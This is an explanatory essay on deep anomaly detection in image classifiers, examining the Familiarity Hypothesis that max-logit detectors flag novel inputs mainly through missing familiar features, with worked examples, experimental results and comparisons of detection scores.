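# Can deep anomaly detection avoid relying on the absence of familiar features?

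## What does it mean to detect the absence of familiarity?

Deep anomaly detection uses deep neural networks to identify inputs that do not belong with the data the network learned from. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which learn a fixed list of categories from labelled photographs and then assign every picture to one of them, even when none fits. An anomaly detector adds a score meant to indicate when no category fits. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argued that the best detectors of the time flag a strange picture mainly because it matches few of the patterns the network learned from its training categories, and that anything new in the picture contributes very little. They also asked whether a deep network could detect novelty in any other way.

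The problem arises wherever the world contains more categories than anyone has labelled. A driving system trained on cars, trucks and bicycles will eventually encounter a hoverboard, an electric unicycle or somebody on roller skis. The problem is worse with insects. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a project that assesses the health of streams by counting the insects in them. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa, and a classifier trained on these reached about 90% accuracy. But there are roughly 76,000 species of freshwater insect worldwide, some 1,200 of them in the United States, and a net pulled through a stream also collects leaves and trash. In 2011 a simple estimate put the equal error rate for novel insects at 20%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, one in five known insects raised a false alarm and one in five novel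 insects went undetected. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until someone solved this problem. Unknown insects also often look ordinary. *CUBE* (2026), a recent method for insect recognition, notes that they may share wing shapes, textures and colours with known ones.

A *known class* is one that appears in the training labels, and a *novel class* is one that doesn't. Several research communities work on telling them apart, under different names. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, defined *anomaly detection*, the broadest term, as finding data points that come from a different process than the normal data. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, described *open-set recognition* as the task of assigning a picture a label from the known classes and also scoring whether it belongs to any of them. *Out-of-distribution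 (OOD) detection* means determining whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, however the two differ. Data from the same source is *in-distribution (ID)*. These tasks overlap enough that Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) wrote a survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, largely to put them into one framework.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *semantic shift*, where new classes appear, from *covariate shift*, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes through noise, style or a different camera. It also follows the usual division of semantic shift into *near-OOD* inputs, which closely resemble the known classes, and *far-OOD* inputs, which plainly don't. Dietterich's 2021 lectures show how much the choice between near and far affects an experiment. When a network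 is trained on handwritten digits and tested with pictures of clothing mixed in, the detector can exploit differences in overall image statistics. That help disappears when the network is trained on the digits 1 to 5 and tested on all ten, because the same process produced all the pictures. The second experiment is usually harder and also closer to real use, since a postal-code reader is unlikely to receive pictures of clothing.

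### From a picture to an anomaly score

The classifiers have two parts. An encoder $E$ turns the picture $x$ into a list of numbers, $z = E(x)$, called the picture's *representation*, and a final layer turns this list into one score per class. Each number in $z$ is an *activation*, which measures how strongly one *feature* (a pattern detector inside the network) responds to the picture. In the simplest case, the activation is zero when the pattern is missing and grows as the match improves. One of the networks that Dietterich and Guyer studied has 384 features.

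Each class $k$ has its own list of weights $w_k$, one per feature, and the class's raw score, or *logit*, is the weighted sum of the activations:

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot z = \sum_j w_{k,j}\, z_j$$

A large positive weight means that the feature counts in favour of the class, and a negative weight means that it counts against. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

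$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_m e^{\ell_m}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit, which is also the class with the largest probability.

Either quantity can serve as an anomaly score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest probability, the *max softmax* score, where a low value suggests an anomaly. They reported that random noise fed into their digit classifier received an average top probability of 91%, so this probability should not be read as confidence. The score still works to a degree because real digits tend to receive even higher values, and a detector only needs the two groups to differ. Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), found that a threshold on softmax probabilities improves open-set recognition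 somewhat but doesn't solve the problem of "fooling" images, which show nothing recognisable but which a network labels with confidence.

Vaze and colleagues proposed using the largest logit instead, the *max logit*, again with low values as the warning sign, because softmax discards information about how strongly the features responded overall. For example, if a classifier with two classes gives a picture logits of 14 and 4, the top probability is 0.99995. If every activation were halved, as might happen with an object that only vaguely resembles the first class, the logits would drop to 7 and 2. The max logit would fall by half, but the top probability would only fall to 0.993. Dietterich and Guyer call the max logit of an ordinary, well-trained classifier the "standard model" of novelty detection, and their hypothesis is about this score.

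### Measuring a detector

A score only ranks pictures until somebody picks a threshold, and there are two common ways to evaluate the ranking. Suppose we run a detector on 20 pictures of known classes. Fifteen have a max logit of 14, four have 8 and one has 3. We also run it on five pictures of novel classes, which have max logits of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomaly scores as more anomalous than a random normal input. The 5 novel and 20 known pictures form 5 × 20 = 100 pairs. The novel picture at 2 lies below all 20 known ones, those at 4, 5 and 6 each lie below 19, and the one at 10 lies below 15. In total, 92 pairs are correctly ordered, so the AUROC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

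FPR95 is the share of anomalies that a detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. To accept 19 of the 20 known pictures, the detector must accept every picture with a max logit of at least 8. That includes one of the five novel pictures, the one that scored 10, so FPR95 is 20%. A change in one score can affect FPR95 much more than AUROC. If the novel picture that scored 6 had scored 9, AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.88, but FPR95 would double to 40%.

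Neither number reflects how rare anomalies are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other. If the example's detector is run on 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are novel, it catches 80 of the novel ones but also flags 5% of the 9,900 known ones. That makes 495 false alarms, so about six alarms in seven are wrong. Dietterich's lectures treat the reverse of FPR95 as more relevant to safety. This is the rate of false alarms when the detector catches 95% of the novelties. But setting that threshold requires some idea of how novel classes will score, whereas setting the threshold for FPR95 requires only pictures of known classes.

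### The hypothesis, and an elephant

The Familiarity Hypothesis states that the standard model succeeds primarily by "detecting the absence of familiar features in an image" and not by detecting novel ones. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of features, and training gives each known class positive weights on the features that usually accompany it. A novel object tends to have fewer of the patterns associated with any known class, so fewer of the positively weighted features respond and every logit, including the largest, stays low. Other features respond when an expected pattern is missing. If such a feature has a negative weight for a class, its response also lowers the logit, and Dietterich and Guyer count this as missing familiarity too. The word "primarily" makes the hypothesis quantitative, and they tested it by blurring objects out of photographs and measuring which features changed.

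People who see their first elephant notice the trunk and the tusks. On Dietterich's account, a network that has never trained on elephants flags one because the elephant's head fails to activate the features the network has for other animals' heads. The trunk contributes only because it takes the place of a muzzle, which would have activated some of those features.

Now we make the elephant a known class with just three features: ears with weight 2, trunk with weight 2 and legs with weight 1. An ordinary elephant activates them at 3, 3 and 2, which gives a logit of 2·3 + 2·3 + 1·2 = 14. A real classifier would compute such a sum for every known class and keep the largest. We assume the other classes score lower, so we need only the elephant's logit, and we keep the threshold of 8.

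| Picture | Ears (weight 2) | Trunk (weight 2) | Legs (weight 1) | Elephant logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elephant | 3 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Novel animal | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Elephant half behind a wall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Elephant with wings | 3 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Elephant beside the novel animal | 3 | 3 | 2 | 14 |

The detector gets the first two rows right and the other three wrong. The wall hides most of the elephant's head, so the score falls to 4 and the detector raises a false alarm on a known animal. The detector treats the winged elephant as an ordinary one because no feature responds to wings. This example comes from Dietterich, who lists it among the disadvantages of familiarity-based detection. In the last row, the elephant alone activates all the elephant features, so the detector misses the animal next to it. This assumes that each feature's value is its best match anywhere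 in the picture. Many networks average over the picture instead, which would lower the elephant's score somewhat. Later sections test each method on these three cases: a known object partly hidden, a known object with a novel part added, and a known object beside a novel one.

The errors have different causes, though. The half-hidden elephant and the novel animal have the same logit but different activations, (0, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 2) respectively. The weighted sum discards this difference, but another score computed from $z$ might recover it. The winged elephant has exactly the same activations as the ordinary elephant, so no score computed from $z$ can distinguish them.

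A classifier that also trained on birds may well have a feature for wings, but its max logit can still fail to flag the winged elephant. Suppose the elephant activates this feature at 3. If the elephant class gives wings a weight of 0, the logit stays at 14, and if the weight is −1, the logit drops to 11, still well above the threshold. The animal is strange because it has both a trunk and wings, but the logit is a sum that treats each feature separately and has no term for combinations. Dietterich concludes in his slides that detecting novelty requires distances between representations or a model of which features occur together.

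Ordinary novel classes can also score too high. A mammoth, which has no wings, would score close to 14 in the example because it has ears, a trunk and legs. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this the "familiarity trap": models tend to confidently mistake novel categories for very similar training categories. The resemblance need not be obvious to a person. Li and colleagues imagine a network trained only to tell cars from trucks, which may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog matches some of the features that separate the two vehicles.

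The max logit does have an advantage. It compares an image to each class using the features that matter for that class, so nobody has to choose a general measure of distance between images, which is hard to do well.

### Two readings of the question

Whether deep anomaly detection can avoid relying on the absence of familiar features depends on what counts as avoiding it. On a narrow reading, a detector must not depend on weak responses from class features. On a broad reading, it must not depend on any failure to match the training data, so it needs positive evidence that something new is present.

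A six-legged elephant shows how the narrow and broad readings differ. If the legs feature responds at 6 instead of 2, and the ears and trunk features respond as usual, the logit is 18, so by the max logit this animal is more of an elephant than an ordinary one. A detector that measures distance in activation space would place it 4 units from the ordinary elephant at (3, 3, 2) and could flag it. No class feature responded weakly, so on the narrow reading this detector doesn't rely on the absence of familiarity. It still does on the broad reading, because it only measures how badly the picture fits what came before.

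The broad reading may look like a philosopher's demand, but there is a statistical argument behind it. By Bayes' rule, as Li and colleagues write it, the evidence that an input $x$ is OOD depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ describes the training data. A detector that knows only the training data has the denominator and nothing else. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example in which the known data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the novel data follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. Inputs at −3 and +3 are equally improbable as known data, and a detector of misfit must treat them the same. But +3 is about 55 times more probable under the novel curve than under the known one, while −3 is about 3,000 times less probable. Only someone with information about the novelties could tell that the first is a likely novelty and the second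 an unusual member of the known group.

The answer may therefore depend on which test we use. Passing the narrow test requires a different way of comparing a picture with the training data, and there are many candidates. For the broad test, somebody has to supply the numerator, either by collecting examples of novelty or by assuming something about what novelties look like. The obvious approach is to add an "anything else" class to the classifier, but Li and colleagues object that this works only if the examples in that class share some structure and represent what the system will later meet. They consider that assumption unrealistic in autonomous driving, where the surprise is different each time. Read strictly, the broad test might also rule out every detector, because "new" means new relative to something. Even a detector that responds directly to wings needs the training data to establish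 that elephants don't have them. A workable version of the test requires that something in the picture actively support the verdict, with the training data serving only as the standard of comparison.

Some recent methods are presented as going beyond familiarity, but the narrow and broad readings classify them differently than their descriptions suggest. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) observes that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies caused by truly novel ones, as in the winged elephant example. It captures novel features as "unexplained observations", the parts of the input that the model of normal data does not account for. This meets the narrow test, but it is doubtful that it meets the broad one, since being unexplained is itself a way of failing to match. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) keeps the requirement of familiar features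 and adds a check for the lack of unfamiliar ones, using information that the classifier's small weights would otherwise suppress. It therefore still depends partly on familiarity, even on the narrow reading.

Dietterich and Guyer conclude that detection by missing familiarity appears to be an inherent consequence of learning representations from data without the novel classes. Dietterich is more hopeful in the abstract of a talk in Oregon State University's *AI Seminar*, which holds that networks could go further by learning to represent objects by disentangled attributes, meaning separate properties that vary independently. This would support outlier detection. The model for this is probably the kind of data where outlier detection has always worked, such as Ronald Fisher's classic iris measurements, which Dietterich and Guyer use as an illustration. A botanist who knew only the species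 versicolor and virginica would spot setosa at once by its much shorter petals, because petal length is a column in the table whichever species the botanist has met. A network that recorded the number of legs as reliably would catch the six-legged elephant, though still as a misfit.

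## What is the evidence that detectors work this way?

Before anyone proposed the Familiarity Hypothesis, several research groups had noticed that pictures of novel classes produce weaker activations than pictures of known ones. They usually measured this by the length, or *norm*, of the representation:

$$\lVert z \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2}$$

The ordinary elephant, with activations of (3, 3, 2), has a norm of about 4.7, and the novel animal at (1, 0, 2) has one of about 2.2. The norm matters to a max-logit detector because the logit of class $k$ equals

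$$\ell_k = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the class's weights and the picture's activations.

### Fewer strong activations

Dietterich and Guyer collected several examples of this. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs of animals and vehicles. By the end of training, norms were much smaller for the four classes left out than for the six included. Tack and colleagues saw the same gap in 2020 in a network trained without class labels, so the gap isn't limited to classifiers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) found in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that novel inputs gather around a single point in the space of activations, and they used the distance from that point as an anomaly score. Dietterich and Guyer also mapped the activations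 of their own CIFAR-10 network. Training had pulled the known classes outward into six clusters, while most of the novel pictures lay in the middle.

Showing hundreds of features on a two-dimensional map can distort distances, so counting active features gives firmer evidence. A small norm could mean that every feature responds a little less, or that fewer features respond strongly. In Dietterich and Guyer's network, pictures of known classes had an average of about 10 features with activations above 1, while pictures of novel classes had about 6. The novel pictures had fewer active features at every threshold except the very lowest. This fits the hypothesis, but novel pictures still strongly activated more than half as many features as familiar ones.

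A classifier's training loss falls as the probability of the correct class approaches one, and lengthening the representation can raise that probability. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) therefore attributes the lower norms of unseen images to training that increases the norms of the images it uses. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that this difference in norms develops in the hidden layers during training and persists even when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks all the norms.

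*T2FNorm* (2023) connects the gap to ReLU, a function in many networks that sets negative values to zero. If a positive activation means that a known-class feature is present, a picture without such features must have a small norm. The method rescales representations to a fixed length during training but not during scoring, because rescaling a novel picture then would make it resemble a known one. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that the mean, spread and maximum of activations are all higher for known inputs in most feature dimensions. The maximum separates known from novel inputs better than the mean does, as we would expect if known objects produce a few sharp responses and novel ones produce weak, even responses.

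This evidence doesn't show which features are missing. If the missing features described backgrounds, such as grass behind dogs or sky behind aeroplanes, a known object in an unusual place would also have a small norm, because the detector would be responding to the background.

### Blurring the object out of the picture

To find out whether the missing features belong to the object, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with the exact outline of each object. They discarded pictures with several objects and ignored people and chairs, which often appear alongside other things. This left only 3,794 pictures, so they added 295,434 from ImageNet, a much larger collection, after merging its narrower classes, such as dog breeds, into broader ones. They dropped cows, horses and sheep because ImageNet had no examples to add. Of the remaining 15 classes, they chose eight at random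 as known: aeroplane, bicycle, bird, boat, dining table, dog, potted plant and train. The other seven, bottle, bus, car, cat, motorbike, sofa and television monitor, became the novel classes.

They then made a copy of each picture in which they replaced the object's pixels with heavily blurred ones and left the background untouched. Any feature that changes between the two versions must depend at least partly on the object. If $z_{ij}$ is the activation of feature $j$ on picture $i$, and $\tilde z_{ij}$ is its activation on the blurred copy, the *on-object score* of the feature for class $k$ is the average change over the $N_k$ pictures of that class:

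$$OO(j,k) = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\left(z_{ij}-\tilde z_{ij}\right)$$

A score above 0.02 makes the feature a *presence feature* for that class, since blurring the object weakens it. A score below −0.02 makes it an *absence feature*, which responds more strongly once the object has gone. A network can build one by starting from a large constant and subtracting the activation of a pattern detector. Anything between the two thresholds counts as neutral. The sign of the feature's weight then determines what blurring does to the class's logit:

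| | Positive weight | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Presence feature (blurring weakens it) | Positive presence: logit falls | Negative presence: logit rises |
| Absence feature (blurring strengthens it) | Positive absence: logit rises | Negative absence: logit falls |

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so training alone doesn't determine whether a weight is positive or negative. Dietterich and Guyer started from small weights and applied weight decay, and each feature's weights ended up summing to almost zero across the classes. A negative weight in their network therefore does count against a class relative to the others.

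If the hypothesis is right, a novel object should affect the logit in much the same way as a blurred known one. Most of the loss should come from positive presence features that fail to respond and negative absence features that do respond. To check this, the study multiplied each activation by its weight, which gives the feature's contribution to the logit, and compared the result with the average contribution for the class:

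$$\delta_{ijk} = \bar c_{jk} - w_{jk}\,z_{ij}$$

Here $\bar c_{jk}$ is the average for known pictures of class $k$, and a positive $\delta$ means that the feature contributed less than usual. Image 838 had the lowest max logit of all the novel pictures. Its positive presence features accounted for a loss of 6.232, its negative absence features for 1.114, its negative presence features for 0.130 and its positive absence features for 0.050. The first two types, which are the ones in the hypothesis, produced about 98% of the loss across the four types, and positive presence features alone produced 83%.

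Image 838 is an extreme case, but the same breakdown for all 857 novel pictures gave a similar result. Positive presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score. They contributed far less than usual in the pictures that looked most novel to the detector, and more than in an average picture of the known class in those that looked least novel. Detection accuracy followed the same pattern. Negative presence features, which would lower the score when their pattern appeared, contributed almost nothing.

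This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, but it has limitations. Blurring leaves the object's outline intact, so a feature that responds only to the outline may count as neutral even though it describes the object. Dietterich and Guyer acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that when one feature combines several patterns, the score measures only their net effect. The breakdown covers only one data set, and the detector didn't work very well on it, with an AUROC of 0.671.

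Neutral features leave another gap in the evidence. A feature for bird wings would hardly respond to a dog, whether sharp or blurred, so it would count as neutral for the dog class. If a novel object activated this feature and it had a negative weight for dogs, the dog logit would fall because of something present in the picture, and none of the four totals would include that drop. Positive presence features explain nearly all the variation, which suggests that such cases were rare, but the published comparison gives no total for neutral features.

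### Missing or suppressed?

A feature may also respond weakly because a pattern that suppresses it is present. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues studied this effect in image classifiers in *What is Missing?* (2026). For each feature in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In VGG19, an older convolutional network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the feature least. In another network, ResNet-50, the values were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03.

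The patch covered only a corner of the picture, so in most cases the object that had activated the feature should still have been largely visible. The content of the patch had weakened the feature's response. When Hesse and colleagues examined features that were important for particular classes, they found that the suppressing patterns often came from closely related classes. For example, a feature that helped identify Border Collies responded less when patterns typical of Leonbergers, another breed of dog, appeared.

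This complicates the breakdown of image 838. A positive presence feature can activate weakly because the novel object lacks the right pattern or because it has a pattern that belongs to a competing class, and the blurring experiment doesn't separate the two. The second cause is a kind of positive evidence, which should matter little under the hypothesis. But the network learned the suppressing pattern from its training classes, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a pattern absent from the training data, such as the wings on the elephant, would reliably suppress a feature.

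Suppression may also help networks recognise partly hidden objects. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a network can recognise a Border Collie with a covered snout more confidently if it detects no Leonberger features. The absence of Leonberger features then partly makes up for the missing Border Collie features.

### Testing the predictions

Dietterich and Guyer also derived predictions from the hypothesis. One was that the max logit would detect novelty better than Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation lies from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread of the data. The distance uses a single scale for all classes, whereas the logit uses weights that training has chosen separately for each class. They compared the two scores on five data sets, along with DICE, a method that keeps only the 10% of final-layer weights that usually contribute most to a class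 and discards the rest, including all the negative ones. The values below are AUROCs.

| Data set | Known / novel classes | Max logit | DICE | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 0.757 | 0.738 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 6 / 4 | 0.814 | 0.771 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easy split | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, hard split | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.733 | 0.515 |

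The max logit beat Mahalanobis distance by a wide margin every time. DICE was close behind the max logit on most of the data sets and very slightly ahead on the hard ImageNet split. The DICE results also support the hypothesis, though the study doesn't emphasise this. If detection depended heavily on negative weights on unexpected patterns, removing them all should have hurt performance badly, but DICE lost at most 0.043. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because DICE also combines the logits differently at the end.

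Another prediction was that covering a known object would make it seem novel. The study tested this by blurring the known objects and leaving the novel ones sharp. AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540 (95% confidence interval 0.509 to 0.571), so the detector's scores barely separated blurred known objects from sharp novel ones.

The result agrees with the prediction, but it is a weak test of the half-hidden elephant case. Blurring removed most of the whole object's detail, and Dietterich and Guyer call it an extreme form of occlusion. A person might also fail to recognise what was left. A large smear in the middle of a sharp photograph is also unusual in itself, so a detector that responded to positive signs of novelty might flag it too. A better test would be to cover more and more of an object with ordinary things, such as walls or branches. A third prediction, that training on additional labelled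 classes would improve detection, also held.

The study argued that detectors could fail in two other ways, but tested neither. First, a detector could miss a novel object when a known object is beside it in the picture. The PASCAL experiment couldn't have revealed this because it excluded pictures with several objects. Second, someone could hide a novel object by making small, deliberate changes to the pixels.

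### A contrary result from larger models

The prediction about Mahalanobis distance has not held up well. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared detectors on 44 public ImageNet models, many larger and newer than the networks in the 2022 study, using five sets of novel pictures. Mahalanobis distance did better than the max logit, with an average FPR95 of 42.5% compared with 49.0%. Rescaling every representation to length one before measuring distances lowered the 42.5% to 34.9%.

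Mahalanobis distance also did better than the max logit on models that had not first trained on a larger collection of pictures, so better features from that extra training don't fully explain its advantage. For a ConvNeXt network trained on ImageNet alone, the max logit had an FPR95 of 70.2% and the distance had 54.2%. The method of training seems to matter more. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the max logit had 75.8% and the distance had 49.5%. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, which pulls representations of the same class together, the max logit had 48.4% and the distance had 95.5%, which is no better than guessing.

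Müller and Hein also contradict the observation about norms. In the models they examined, natural pictures of novel classes tend to have larger norms than ImageNet pictures, though artificial images, such as a plain black square, often have small ones. They note that Park and colleagues drew their evidence mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time, and conclude that the pattern doesn't hold in general. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* had earlier warned that unrecognisable images can activate a network's filters, and that the last block of layers isn't always the best place to measure the norm. *Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) had also described a single measure of activation as unsuitable when there are very many known classes.

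Large norms don't refute the hypothesis, because it concerns the features of each class, not total activation. Suppose a novel animal activates nine features at a strength of 2, but only three of them are the elephant's ears, trunk and legs. Its norm is 6, compared with 4.7 for the ordinary elephant, yet its elephant logit is only 2·2 + 2·2 + 1·2 = 10, compared with 14, because it has many familiar features but too few from any one class. The max logit also still helped somewhat to distinguish novel images in these models. On NINCO, a set of novel pictures that its makers checked for stray known classes, its FPR95 averaged 55.2%, compared with about 95% for guessing. Norm and familiarity are also less closely linked in many of these models, because their activations can be negative and a large norm need not mean that many patterns are present. Only a breakdown like the one for PASCAL could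 show whether missing class features still explain the score.

The two sets of results may share a cause. In several of the models, Müller and Hein found that Mahalanobis distance grows with the norm, so novel pictures with small norms pass as normal. When they halved the norms of the novel pictures in one model, the detector classified all of them as normal. The novel pictures in Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-10 network did have small norms. If the same was true of their other networks, it could explain why Mahalanobis distance did so badly there, and even fell below chance on ImageNette. In that case, the weak activations that helped the max logit would have hurt Mahalanobis distance, and the comparison would be poor evidence that class-specific weights are important, which was the point of the prediction.

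### Close relatives and deliberate changes

Lang and colleagues used photographs of wild species to measure the familiarity trap, in which a network mistakes a novel class for a similar known one. They trained networks from scratch on 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species, then grouped novel species by the number of steps up the tree of life to the nearest ancestor shared with a known species. For novel species one step away, the max logit reached an AUROC of 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. Detection generally improved with distance, as the hypothesis implies.

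The exception was the largest distance, where the novel pictures showed plants and fungi and performance dropped again. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants seemed familiar because they had appeared in the background of many training photographs. If so, background features can also contribute to familiarity, an effect the PASCAL experiment was not designed to measure.

Other kinds of score did no better on the closest relatives. With groups of five networks, the max logit reached 70.1% for birds one step away, compared with 67.0% for a score based on disagreement among the networks and 64.1% for the distance to the nearest training picture. Lang and colleagues then tried to remove the features that related species share by penalising the network if its representation encoded a bird's broader group. This raised the AUROC of single networks from 68.0% to 69.9%. But rewarding the network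 for representing the broader groups also raised it, to 69.3%, and for insects both treatments gave 76.6%. It is plausible that shared features cause the trap, but these results are too similar to establish it.

Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction about deliberate changes to pixels in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*. They used 20 classes from a reduced version of ImageNet as known and 180 as novel, and confirmed that raising the max logit is very easy. Lowering it was harder, which makes sense because an attacker can raise the max logit by strengthening one class but must weaken every high-scoring class to lower it.

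When all the pictures were changed to raise their scores, the scores of known pictures rose along with those of novel ones and the ranking mostly survived, but changing all the pictures to lower their scores destroyed it. An attacker who knew which pictures were novel could reverse the ranking almost completely. The experiment covered one data set and one type of network. It supports the Familiarity Hypothesis only modestly, because small deliberate changes also fool ordinary classifiers and might fool a detector that worked in some other way.

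A side experiment by Enevoldsen and colleagues is more informative about the mechanism. They tested whether novel pictures react differently to such changes, which would provide a separate signal of novelty. A score based on this reaction reached an AUROC of 0.81, close to the max logit's 0.83. But known and novel pictures that started with the same max logit reacted almost identically, so the new score seems to be another measure of familiarity.

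### What the network had to learn

Dietterich and Guyer compare the limits of deep networks to those of kittens in a 1970 experiment by Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper, who raised each kitten among only vertical or only horizontal stripes. When the experimenters held a rod upright and shook it, a kitten raised with vertical stripes ran to play with it, while one raised with horizontal stripes ignored it. When they held the rod flat, the reactions reversed. Similarly, a network may detect only the kinds of variation present in its training data.

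Xu, Keuper and Kao (2024) tested a simple version of this idea with coloured shapes in *Know Yourself Better*. One network learned to separate blue circles from red rectangles, which it could do by colour alone. A second also had to recognise red circles, so it needed shape as well. Both were then tested on a blue rectangle, a new combination of a familiar colour and a familiar shape. With the norm as the anomaly score, the first network reached an AUROC of 81.1% and the second 97%. If the hypothesis is right, the second network did better because it had a circle feature that the blue rectangle did not activate.

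Adding a class also gave the second network 300 training pictures instead of 200, so shape may not be the only reason for the improvement. The size of the improvement also depended on the score used. Max softmax was already at 98.2%, so it had little room to improve, and it rose only to 99.1%. The first network's representation also held some information about shape, although its original task had never required it. When Xu and colleagues froze the network's layers up to the representation and retrained the rest on colourless outlines, it told circles from rectangles 62% of the time, compared with 72% for the second network and 50% for guessing.

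## Do learned representations contain the information needed?

An anomaly score computed from a representation can use only information the encoder has kept. The winged elephant had the same activations as an ordinary one, so no score could separate the two. Real pictures rarely produce identical activations, so the degree of overlap between the representations of novel and known pictures matters more in practice. A better score won't help if they overlap heavily. If detectors miss novel pictures without heavy overlap, the problem is the score, so it makes sense to examine the representation before choosing a score.

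### What a classifier has reason to keep

Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, gives the usual argument for doubting that learned representations contain the information needed to detect anomalies. Naming one of $k$ classes takes only $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ bits, which is 3 bits for six classes and 7 bits for eighty. Training rewards a classifier only for naming the class correctly, so we should expect the network to discard any information the name doesn't require. Dietterich holds the same view of supervised learning and adds that the representations of many novel images fall within clusters of known ones. In an article by the Future of Life Institute, he argues that the field must abandon or greatly modify discriminative training, which teaches a network only to tell classes apart.

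Dietterich and Guyer's comparison with kittens is relevant here because the kittens lacked feature detectors. Blakemore and Cooper (1970) explain in *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment* that each neuron in a normal cat's visual cortex prefers edges at a particular angle, and that together the neurons cover every angle. Blakemore and Mitchell, in *Environmental Modification of the Visual Cortex and the Neural Basis of Learning*, describe raising the two kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day inside a cylinder painted with stripes of one orientation, where they spent almost 300 hours in total. Electrode recordings then showed hardly any neurons in either animal that responded selectively to the orientation it had not seen. If a kitten ignored a rod held at that orientation, it was probably because the later stages of its brain received almost no information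 about the rod.

*Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) provides some evidence that networks and kittens respond similarly to impaired visual input. It compares networks trained on images with a cataract-like defect to kittens deprived of sight in one eye, and finds similar trends in how much performance they lost. However, the kittens were tested on sharpness of vision and the networks on image classification.

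The analogy is also imperfect, because the kittens never saw the missing orientation, whereas a classifier receives every detail of its training pictures and may drop some because it doesn't need them to predict the labels. This suggests using either more varied pictures or a task that requires the network to learn more from the same pictures. Dietterich favours variety and proposes training on all available data, along with synthetic pictures and artificial changes such as rotation, snow and noise. A Onewheel, a self-balancing board with a single wheel, would still be novel to such a network, but the network should have the features to represent it.

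The counting argument only shows what a classifier can discard, so how much a representation keeps has to be measured. The networks Garrepalli used represent each input with 512 numbers, which can hold far more than 3 bits, and the usual training loss doesn't penalise a network for keeping extra detail. The network that Xu and colleagues trained to tell blue circles from red rectangles kept some information about shape even though colour was enough.

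### Garrepalli's two oracles

An *oracle detector* is a classifier trained on real anomalies, unlike an ordinary detector. Garrepalli trained an encoder in the normal way on 60% of the pictures of the known classes, then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell known from novel pictures using only their representations. The forest's training set contained another 20% of the known pictures and an equal number of novel ones, and its test set contained the remaining 20% and as many novel ones. If the oracle does well, the representations must contain the information needed, so any failure of an ordinary detector comes from its score.

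In *oracle representation learning*, the encoder trains on all the classes, including the novel ones, and on the test pictures. A random forest then takes the learned representation as input. This estimates the best that the same type of network could do with an ideal representation.

The experiments used six known and four novel classes from CIFAR-10, and 80 known and 20 novel classes from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Some networks learned only to classify, while others, which Garrepalli calls hybrid, also learned to reconstruct the input image from its representation. The table gives AUROCs. For the oracle, it shows the better of two versions on each data set.

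| Data set | Training | Max logit | Oracle detector, ordinary encoder | Oracle detector, oracle encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classification only | 0.776 | 0.905 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hybrid | 0.787 | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classification only | 0.717 | 0.803 | 0.822 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hybrid | 0.724 | 0.828 | 0.857 |

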